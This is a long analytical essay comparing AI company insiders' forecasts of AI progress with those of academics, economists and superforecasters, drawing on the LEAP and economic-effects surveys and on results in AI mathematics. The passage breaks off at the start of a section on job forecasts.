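Someone who repeats a claim carefully still can't pass on an affiliation that the original author never gave. In 2024 seventeen authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the seventeen had ties, not mentioned in the article, to companies that AI regulation could affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such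 as Databricks and World Labs.

In October 2024 the article gained a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations", but the note did not name the people or the companies. A legislator who wanted those names would have had to look up all seventeen authors.

Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden". They argue for the opposite view of regulation, so they gain if the article looks compromised, and "hidden" is a strong word for jobs they could identify from outside. They identified no such ties for the other twelve authors, who signed the same argument. The omission still matters, because anyone who later cites the article as the view of seventeen academics will repeat a description that was incomplete from the start.

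### Tracing a claim to its first source

Suppose a friend says GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems and sends a link to the technology site Slashdot. You can trace the claim to its source with the following steps.

1. Write down who is supposed to have said it, when, and with which verb. Slashdot names Weil, whose verb was "found", so the friend has already changed the claim to "solved".

2. Follow the links until you reach the speaker's own words. Slashdot credits The Decoder, which shows an image of the post that it got from someone else, because Weil had deleted the original. The two sites therefore count as one source. When an original is gone, compare several copies. eWeek has Weil writing "They have all been open for decades" and Sherwood News has "These have all been open for decades", so somebody miscopied a word. But both give "found solutions" and "previously unsolved", which are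 the words that matter.

3. Ask how the speaker knew. Weil was passing on Sellke's post about problems "listed as open". The list is Bloom's, and Bloom says that "open" means he hasn't seen a solution. A reader in a hurry can stop here, since this is enough to reject "previously unsolved".

4. Look at the proof, data or document behind the claim. The November paper gives the numbers of all ten problems. One of them, 1043, asks about the shadow that a certain kind of shape casts on a line. A mathematician named Pommerenke answered it in 1961, in a brief remark between two theorems, relying on a paper he had published in German two years before. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that Sellke and his co-author Mehtaab Sawhney could verify them. So GPT-5 found the solution, Pommerenke proved it, and Sellke and Sawhney checked it.

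5. Search for later statements by everyone involved, and note whom they worked for. Weil, Bubeck and Sellke all worked for OpenAI when they made the claim, and all three signed the paper that corrected it.

An accurate version of the friend's claim is that OpenAI employees reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those solutions.

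## Whether AI company staff forecast differently in surveys

Two recent studies asked AI company staff, professors and economists the same questions and found that the groups gave similar answers. If a financial stake pushed people towards dramatic forecasts, the staff should have predicted faster change than the others. Several heads of AI companies, however, publicly predict much faster change.

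### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It surveys the same people roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the first three rounds. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also included 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate.

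The "industry" group is broad. Of its 76 members, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 work for other large or well-funded AI companies or helped build leading models. The remaining 35 joined in other ways, such as on a fellow panelist's recommendation.

Experts receive about $167 per survey and can also win prizes for accuracy. The prizes are based on scoring rules like the Brier score, so a respondent who exaggerates can expect to earn less. But these sums are tiny compared with the value of an AI company's shares.

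Murphy and colleagues compared the four expert groups in pairs on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, six for each forecast, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, about 20 would be significant by chance if the groups held identical views.

Murphy and colleagues describe the 32 differences as similar to what chance would produce. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce that many in only about one in a hundred surveys. But the comparisons overlap heavily, because the same people forecast the same thing for 2027 and again for 2030, and an unusual set of respondents can create several differences at once. So chance remains a reasonable explanation. Half of the comparisons, 204, were between industry staff and another group. The total of 32 does not show how many of the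 differences were among those 204, or whether industry staff forecast faster progress.

Surveys of small groups can also miss real differences. The second wave of LEAP (2025) had answers from 57 people in industry and 60 economists. Experts as a whole expected somewhat faster progress than the public. If an expert and a member of the public are picked at random, the expert gives the faster forecast about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. If industry staff differed from economists by as much, a comparison of groups this small would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

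If industry staff had differed from all three other groups by as much as experts differ from the public, about 70 of the 204 comparisons should have been significant, but the whole study found only 32. This estimate is rough because the questions overlap, but industry staff probably differ from other experts by less than experts differ from the public. The study could easily have missed a smaller difference.

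### How far the executives are from the panel

Murphy and colleagues compare the panel's answers with public statements by the heads of AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". The same month Sam Altman of OpenAI said artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk gave a probability of about 100% that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

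The panel considered three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The average expert gave it a 23% chance, and the middle half of the experts gave it between 10% and 30%. Murphy and colleagues concede that they cannot compare these answers directly with the executives' statements, since the executives were not answering the same question. But someone who gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance does not share Musk's view.

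Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is a less clear case. In August 2025 he expected AI with all human cognitive abilities "maybe in the next five to 10 years", possibly towards the lower end. An expert who gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of happening by 2030 could agree with him.

### The wording error in LEAP's scenario question

LEAP asked what percentage of its own panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made by then, so the 23% was not really a probability.

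Suppose an engineer is sure that progress will fall between "moderate" and "rapid", and expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, so she answers 23%. An economist thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. He might also answer 23%, the weighted average of the two outcomes, or he might answer 0%, the more likely outcome. Two people who both answer 23% may therefore hold quite different beliefs, and someone who shares the economist's view may give a different answer from his.

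When the institute released the study on 10 November 2025, it presented the result as a 23% chance. Four days later, Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025). Bouchard first objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and Bouchard worried that the choices would pull their answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, the study's first author, replied that the words "best matching" meant the slow option also covered slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. He agreed that the report should have included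 those words.

On 20 November Bouchard added the more serious objection, that a forecast of how a panel will vote is not a probability. Murphy had defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but according to Bouchard, another forum user, titotal, convinced the institute that this was an error. By 2 December the report said that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A few days later titotal set out the problem in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

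The error matters for comparing industry staff with everyone else. Every group is predicting the vote of the same panel, so their answers may be closer together than their beliefs. For example, an engineer who privately expects rapid progress but knows that the panel is full of doubters should give a low number. This question accounts for only a handful of the 408 comparisons, so the overall result hardly depends on it, but the contrast with the executives depends on it much more.

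### A survey about the economy

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected longer and more detailed forecasts from economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Experts received $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and could win $500 for an especially good written explanation.

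Respondents forecast the American economy for 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also gave a probability for each scenario. The scenarios separate forecasts of AI's capabilities from forecasts of its economic effects.

The results combine 27 AI company employees and 25 policy researchers as "AI experts". The first row of this table gives averages, and the other rows give medians.

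| | Economists | AI company staff and policy researchers | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

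On most rows, the groups differ little from one another, and less than members of the same group do. For instance, the average probability of slow progress ranged from 38% to 45% across the groups, while the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

The AI experts and the economists differed most on economic growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. The AI experts' median forecast was 5.3% and the economists' was 3.5%. A quarter of the AI experts expected 10% or more. But the AI experts also expected worse outcomes for workers, with unemployment of 8% in 2050 under rapid progress, against the economists' 6%, and a lower median household income. Those forecasts would be an odd way to make AI attractive to the public, though they might appeal to investors.

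The paper's appendices give the ages and sexes of the AI company staff separately, but their tables of forecasts pool them with the policy researchers too. The average probability of rapid progress still puts a limit on what the staff can have said. An average of 16.1% across 52 people adds up to about 837 percentage points. If all 25 policy researchers had answered zero, the 27 staff would have averaged 837 / 27 = 31%. If the policy researchers had matched the economists' 14%, the staff would have averaged 18%. The staff who took part therefore thought, on average, that rapid progress by 2030 was unlikely. (Medians don't add up in this way, so the same trick doesn't work for the other rows.)

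Karger and colleagues also found that about 84% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 reflects each person's own uncertainty. Another 16% comes from disagreement about growth under the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios are. The pattern among the AI experts is much the same. Insiders' special knowledge is mostly about how quickly the models are improving, so these results limit its value for forecasting growth.

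The split may exaggerate the point, because the scenarios combine progress in software with progress in robotics, and two people who both assumed "rapid" progress may have been imagining different technology. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because the written explanations described broadly similar technology.

### Who answered and who did not

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts. Of these, 147 (3%) completed the survey, and 121 passed a check that they met the criteria. AI company staff responded at a lower rate. The researchers sent them about 2,200 invitations, including some duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. Most of these invitations went to staff at heavily funded AI companies in general, and only 454 went to staff at the companies listed as being behind the leading models.

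LEAP had the same difficulty. Only 57 of the 1,640 people it listed in industry took part (3.5%), compared with about 8.5% of computer scientists and economists and 11% of policy researchers. The 76 in industry include people LEAP first listed under another group. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered.

Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving the laboratory employees' answers more weight, which raised their share to 16% and left the main results unchanged. But weighting works only if the employees who answered resemble those who did not. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 staff, half of whom expect rapid change, and 10 people from that half answer a survey along with 30 from the other half. Only a quarter of the replies predict rapid change, and counting every reply twice would leave that fraction the same.

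Nobody knows whether the staff who ignored these surveys expect faster change than those who answered. An engineer who thinks AI will transform the world within three years may see no point in spending eight hours on a questionnaire for $100 an hour. But people who enjoy thinking about the future of AI may be more likely both to answer and to predict dramatic change. LEAP's sample overrepresented people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long taken extreme outcomes from AI seriously. They made up about 28% of respondents, compared with 14% of the people invited. Giving their answers less weight did not meaningfully change the results.

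The other expert groups have stakes too. An economist who studies AI gains attention and funding if AI matters, and some of the policy researchers work for organisations that campaign about its dangers. If every expert group is biased in the same direction, comparing them won't reveal it. Superforecasters are a better comparison, since their reputation comes from accuracy on many subjects. In LEAP they expected less progress than the experts in 26% of forecasts and more in only 4%. That might reflect a shared bias among the experts, or knowledge that the superforecasters lacked. In a tournament that began in 2022, both groups significantly underestimated AI progress up to 2025.

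Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the dangers of AI, helped pay for both studies. Most of the experts expect slower change than the executives do, which is not obviously the result such a funder would want.

In February 2026 LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues, this time with computer scientists as a separate group. If AI progress is rapid, the median computer scientist expected growth of 5.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 6.0% for AI company staff and policy researchers together and 4.0% for economists. The computer scientists also expected the largest fall in the share of adults who work or look for work, to 50% by 2050. More than half of LEAP's original computer scientists were professors. So people who know the technology well may expect larger effects wherever they work, in which case an insider's dramatic forecast may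 be due more to technical training than to a financial stake. However, many computer scientists have ties to AI companies, and the results again combine company staff with policy researchers, so we can't see the staff's forecasts separately.

### Private answers and public statements

LEAP quotes its respondents without naming them, so an engineer can't impress investors by giving it a bold forecast. Someone who deliberately exaggerates on stage has little reason to do so in an anonymous survey. The similar answers from staff and economists are therefore no evidence that insiders are candid in public.

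Surveys are better evidence about sincere error, because motivated reasoning and a one-sided workplace would distort private answers as well as public ones. If either effect were large and common, industry staff in LEAP should have forecast noticeably differently from other respondents, but at least those who answered did not.

But the same reasoning counts against an effect from inside knowledge, since staff who had seen unreleased models and learned that change was coming faster should also have stood out. Both effects may be small, or they may cancel out, with an engineer's shares raising her forecast and the failures she sees at work lowering it. Alternatively, staff may have used only public information because of their confidentiality agreements.

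Exaggeration may explain only part of the gap between the executives' forecasts and the survey answers. The executives do have far more at stake than most of their staff, and nobody scores their speeches for accuracy. But people who expect AI to change little seldom found AI companies, so the heads of these companies would probably make unusually bold forecasts even in private. They may also know more about their companies' plans. In addition, Murphy and colleagues quote statements that had already attracted attention, while LEAP records every panelist's answer.

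The gap also doesn't show that the executives are wrong. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, and OpenAI's models solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Later waves of LEAP ask about subjects closer to what executives talk about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the use of AI to speed up AI research. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, which asked when rapid progress will come and closed on 11 May 2026, before the summer's mathematical results. If LEAP repeats those questions, the answers could show whether industry staff changed their forecasts more than the other groups did.

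Both existing studies group people by employer or profession, which reveals little about how much money any of them would gain from being believed. To measure the effect of owning shares, researchers could compare employees who do similar work at the same company but own very different amounts of stock. To measure exaggeration, they would need public and private forecasts from the same people. For example, an executive could answer LEAP's questions under a promise of confidentiality, and the researchers could compare the answers with the executive's speeches from that month.

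## How forecasts about AI in mathematics turned out

Mathematics is a good subject for testing forecasts about AI because a proof either works or doesn't, and anyone can look up when it appeared. Four results are especially useful.

In July 2025 AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which according to Quanta Magazine took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours to find. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that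 the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

| Date | Forecaster and stake at the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, revised 2022 | Christian Szegedy, researcher at Google | AI matches the best mathematicians at solving problems within ten years, later changed to 2026 | Broadly right |
| August 2021 | Contestants with prizes for accuracy | AI scores 12.7% on the MATH test by June 2022 | 50.3% |
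| Early 2022 | Paul Christiano, head of a nonprofit, formerly at OpenAI | 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal score in July 2025 |
| Early 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of a nonprofit that warns about AI | At least 16% chance of the same | Gold-medal score in July 2025 |
| 2023 | Terence Tao, professor, writing for Microsoft | AI is a reliable coauthor by 2026 | Right, if people check its work |
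| January 2025 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | His company is a year to 18 months from solving a Millennium Prize Problem | OpenAI solved one after 20 months |
| March 2025 | Daniel Litt, professor, with $750 at risk | Under 25% chance of top-quality AI papers in number theory by 2030 | Litt conceded by August 2026 |
| Autumn 2025 | LEAP's experts, with various stakes | 60% chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Proofs exist, prize decision pending |

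### The early forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The contestants expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and Steinhardt was surprised by how fast they expected scores to rise after that. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% by the June deadline. The contestants' prizes depended on accuracy, so a financial interest in playing AI down is unlikely to explain why their forecast was so low.

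Christiano and Yudkowsky, whose careers both focus on the dangers of AI, thought AI was unlikely to win an Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. If the 2025 result counts, their Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.71 (lower is better), while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Whether it counts is arguable, because they took their terms from a challenge that required computer-checkable proofs, and the best-known systems in 2025 wrote theirs in ordinary language. The two had agreed that a gold would double the weight of Yudkowsky's opinion relative to Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability. A reader objected that this was far too large a change to base on one contest that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano accepted the point.

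Szegedy's forecast was much bolder. In 2019, according to The New York Times, he predicted that within a decade a computer would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems, and in 2022 he brought the date forward to 2026. He was then at Google, and later co-founded two AI companies, including Math Inc. His date looks very good after Navier–Stokes and Riemann. However, he gave no probability, so nobody can score the forecast, and "match" is vague for systems that are much better at some kinds of mathematics than at others.

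Tao has no such company. He made his forecast in an essay for Microsoft, which had let him try GPT-4 before its release. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) judges that it came true. The article quotes Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, who finds the best models at least as good in his field as a "solid and indefatigable PhD student". But a reliable coauthor's work doesn't usually need checking line by line. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has spent years persuading mathematicians to use Lean, told Roytburg (2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*) that models tend to cover gaps in a long argument with plausible filler. So Tao was right about what people can do with the models, but arguably too early about how far they can trust the models' work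 without checking it.

### LEAP's forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems

Experts in the LEAP survey estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Their median estimates were 10%, 20% and 60%, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less.

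The question has not resolved, so it is too early to mark it as a yes and score everyone. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the rules to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, has to accept the solution. That requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, a panel of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important and probably could not have been produced without AI.

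The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that a decision on the Riemann proof was pending, according to *Math* on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. The institute may also have to decide what counts as publication, because Alpöge released computer code rather than an ordinary paper. The scores for 2040 depend on the institute's decisions.

| Forecast for 2040 | Brier score if the question resolves yes | Brier score if it resolves no |
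|---|---|---|
| Top quartile, 81% | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Median, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Bottom quartile, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The 2040 question now looks very likely to resolve yes. The only Millennium prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came about seven years after the solution, and a similar delay would put a decision in the early 2030s. The 2030 question would then resolve no, so a forecaster who gave a 20% chance of yes by 2030 could get an excellent score of 0.04 despite having badly underestimated AI.

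The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve no, because a solution that first appeared in September 2026 cannot complete a two-year wait by the end of 2027. If it does, the experts who said 10% will score 0.01. Many of the experts who gave low numbers mentioned the two-year rule, and Mayland went down to 2% for that reason alone. A low answer for 2027 therefore doesn't show that an expert thought AI was bad at mathematics.

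The experts' written reasons are more informative than their scores. Those who gave high forecasts often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems. Those who gave low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed his claim. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that "we're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Others thought AI would need an entirely new architecture.

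Mayland said that the biggest factor in his forecast was how seriously to take Hassabis. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, when the other superforecasters' median for 2030 was about 20%. This was good judgement, because although Hassabis has an obvious interest in making Google DeepMind look close to a famous result, he also knew what his team was doing. Hassabis was wrong about which company would reach the result first, and he was at most two months too early, which is a much smaller error than Bridson's.

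### The bet between Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu

In March 2025 Litt, the Toronto mathematician, posted a thread mocking claims that AI would soon be better than people at everything, including smelling flowers. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, offered him a bet. A month later Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a startup that sells simulated tasks for training AI models, so he may already have been planning a business that would benefit from faster AI progress.

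Besiroglu (2025) asked in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* whether the best models of March 2030 could write number theory papers as good as those the Annals of Mathematics was publishing in 2025. The AI would have to do the research without detailed guidance, using at most $100,000 of computing per paper. One lucky paper would not normally be enough, although Besiroglu said a single feat such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis should count. Litt would judge, and he intended to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases.

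Litt gave odds of three to one, so he stood to win $250 or lose $750. Someone taking his side for the money would break even on average if the chance of losing were 25%, because 0.75 × $250 = 0.25 × $750. The bet shows that Litt thought his chance of losing was below 25% and that Besiroglu thought it was above. It doesn't show that Besiroglu expected to win, which people can miss when they describe him as having predicted the result.

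In February 2026, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose his bet, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. He added that he had been badly calibrated about the models that already existed, "let alone near-future models". By 10 August he had conceded, with more than three years left on the bet. He said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that what he had bet against "still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon.

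He had assumed that a model able to write one Annals paper could write any of them, as a strong human mathematician might at least hope to. Instead, the models were very good at a "fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. They still lacked many human skills, but could often compensate with their extensive knowledge.

The results since then fit the terms imperfectly. Navier–Stokes isn't number theory, and OpenAI spent several million dollars on it. The Riemann hypothesis is number theory, but Alpöge guided the search himself, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), though he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. The papers that OpenAI released in October are closer in one respect, since most of them needed only a single prompt and far less than $100,000. Litt could probably have delayed paying by insisting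 on the wording, and the fact that he didn't is a good sign about his forecasts in general.

Besiroglu had previously bet on slower progress. In April 2022 he and Matthew Barnett offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would arrive before 2030. The milestones, listed in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, include a score above 90% on MATH, an Olympiad gold medal and a robot that can unload a dishwasher. Barnett conceded his side within a year, and Manifold traders put the pair's chance of winning at 1.9%. Besiroglu's record therefore includes one bet that badly underestimated progress and one good bet on fast progress, and he changed his position before Mechanize was public. Judging him by the second bet alone would overstate his skill as a forecaster, and it would be wrong to infer from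 his company that he had always been selling fast progress.

### Outsiders' judgements that went out of date

After the Olympiad results of July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not." The proof came sixteen months later, but he was right that nobody could *clearly* see it coming. In the same remark, which Willison (2025) quotes, he also listed the obstacles he saw, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, and allowed that some or all of them might be overcome soon or might have been already.

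Kim Bellard was less careful. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians tested AI on ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Bellard (2026) joked on his blog that AI "might want to stick to writing poems". Three months later an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

By August, judgements of AI's mathematical ability were going out of date within weeks. The Decoder wrote that the Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's site, argued that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and pointed out that no model had built a substantial new theory to solve a problem. It also warned that this distinction might not last "for very long",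 and that AI would probably overcome it sooner rather than later.

The "nowhere near" claim was hard to defend after 8 September. The point about new theories has held up better, because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. The Riemann proof is harder to classify while it exists mainly as millions of lines of code. None of these theorems has brought about the end of mathematics, which is the subject of the essay's title.

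Crowds did no better than individuals. In June 2026, the median forecast of 17 people on the site Metaculus was that an AI working independently would solve a Millennium problem and get the proof into a peer-reviewed journal by December 2035 (Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has the exact terms). In October 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of no proof by either at 86%. Both questions require publication, so some of the caution may have been about getting a proof published. The word "independently" in the Metaculus question is also open to interpretation. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes paper as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

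The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised people even after Navier–Stokes. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to be resolved in 2035.

### Insiders' forecasts that failed

Hassabis's forecast is the clearest recent miss by an insider, though it was a near one. The most famous miss dates from 1958, when Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, who knew as much about AI as anyone alive, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. They were wrong by decades. The first famous proof to depend on a computer, that of the four-colour theorem, came in 1976, and even then people devised the argument and the machine checked cases.

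Insiders can also be too cautious. On 10 August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. A staff member had asked Claude to try seriously to solve the problem, and the model instead improved a related result (Anthropic, 2026). Mathematicians knew that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. An Anthropic employee produced the full proof just over three months later.

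The statement was about techniques, so it may still be correct. But it would have left most readers thinking that the hypothesis would remain unproven for years, so Anthropic played down its chances despite having good reason to exaggerate them. Alpöge, who later proved the hypothesis, was one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had reviewed the August paper.

Failed insider forecasts about mathematics are otherwise hard to find, perhaps partly because insiders make so few forecasts that could be proved wrong. Companies usually announce a theorem once they have a proof. Their mistakes tend to be claims about what a model has already done, such as OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems. On First Proof, OpenAI said a model had solved six of the ten problems, then had to withdraw one of the six.

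### What insiders knew that others didn't

First Proof gives a rough measure of the insiders' advantage. By the corrected count, OpenAI's unreleased model solved five problems, while Bellard reports that publicly released models solved one or two. A mathematician who judged AI by the product she could buy in February 2026 saw a much weaker system than OpenAI's staff did.

People outside AI companies sometimes also have the advantage of seeing models early. Ken Ono had early access through Epoch AI's test project, and YesPress's *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine* describes him waiting a few months for the rest of the world to find out what he had already seen.

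Insiders also know what their company is about to try. In August Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model had so far failed to solve a Millennium problem but might succeed with more computing power. A few weeks later OpenAI put thousands of agents and several million dollars into the Navier–Stokes problem, using a newer model. An outsider forecasting the result would have had to guess both what the models could do and how much OpenAI would spend, while Brown's colleagues could decide the spending themselves.

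Inside knowledge helps with forecasts for the next few months, or perhaps for a year or two if a company has a long project under way, as Google DeepMind did. It cannot explain Szegedy's success, because in 2019 Google had no unreleased model that could prove anything that would have impressed a mathematician. He forecast that a direction of research would succeed, and an outsider could have made the same forecast from published papers.

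### Were the insiders right?

The record only partly supports the conclusion that the people with shares were right and the professors were wrong.

The successes are closely related. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, notes that rival models keep solving the same problems. Three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture at almost the same time, and Anthropic repeated many of OpenAI's results. Suppose an insider had given each of the four results an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and an outsider had given each 40%. If the results were independent, the fact that all four happened would favour the insider by (0.8/0.4)⁴, or 16 to 1. If they all depended on whether the models would keep improving quickly, it would favour the insider by only 2 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere in between, and probably closer to 2 to 1.

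A forecaster who always predicts fast progress will look skilled when progress is fast. Suppose they give every milestone a 90% chance of arriving on time. If eight out of ten do, their average Brier score is (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81)/10 = 0.17, which is respectable (lower is better). If only two do, the score is 0.65. Simon and Newell made their forecast before a decade of slow progress and Szegedy made his before a decade of fast progress, so we can't tell from these two cases whose reasoning was better.

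People also remember Szegedy and Tao because they were right, so complete lists of forecasts are safer evidence. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter about AI, published a small list in January 2026, with ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Some respected acquaintances of the author thought they were too optimistic. The author gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that summer's Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores. The author also gave a 20% chance of AI writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue, and by August thought this had come true in spirit, ignoring the quality of the writing. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, but this was not true of everything on the list. Video and practical organisation were roughly on track, and no AI had planned a wedding.

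The MATH contest and LEAP also have complete records, and in both, people with all kinds of stakes expected slower progress than there was. They give no evidence that insiders did better, since LEAP's industry staff answered the Millennium question much as everyone else did. The insiders who were right, such as Hassabis with his Navier–Stokes team, seem to have had specific knowledge that a job in the industry alone did not provide.

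## How forecasts about jobs and the end of professions turned out

Far fewer forecasts about jobs than about mathematics have been tested. Most of the famous job forecasts have deadlines that haven't passed, and some could never be proved wrong.

| Date | Forecaster and stake at the time | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, professor, also working part-time for Google | AI will outdo radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong about the jobs |
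| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI will be writing 90% of the code | September 2025 | About right at Anthropic, wrong for code in general |
| May 2025 | Amodei | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 at the latest | Open, and too vague to score |
| August 2025 | Elon Musk, head of xAI and Tesla | AI and robots will replace all jobs | 2030 | Open, almost certainly wrong |
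| 2025 | LEAP's experts, with various stakes | White-collar employment will grow by 2% | 2030 | Open |

### Radiologists since 2016

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten years ended in autumn 2026.

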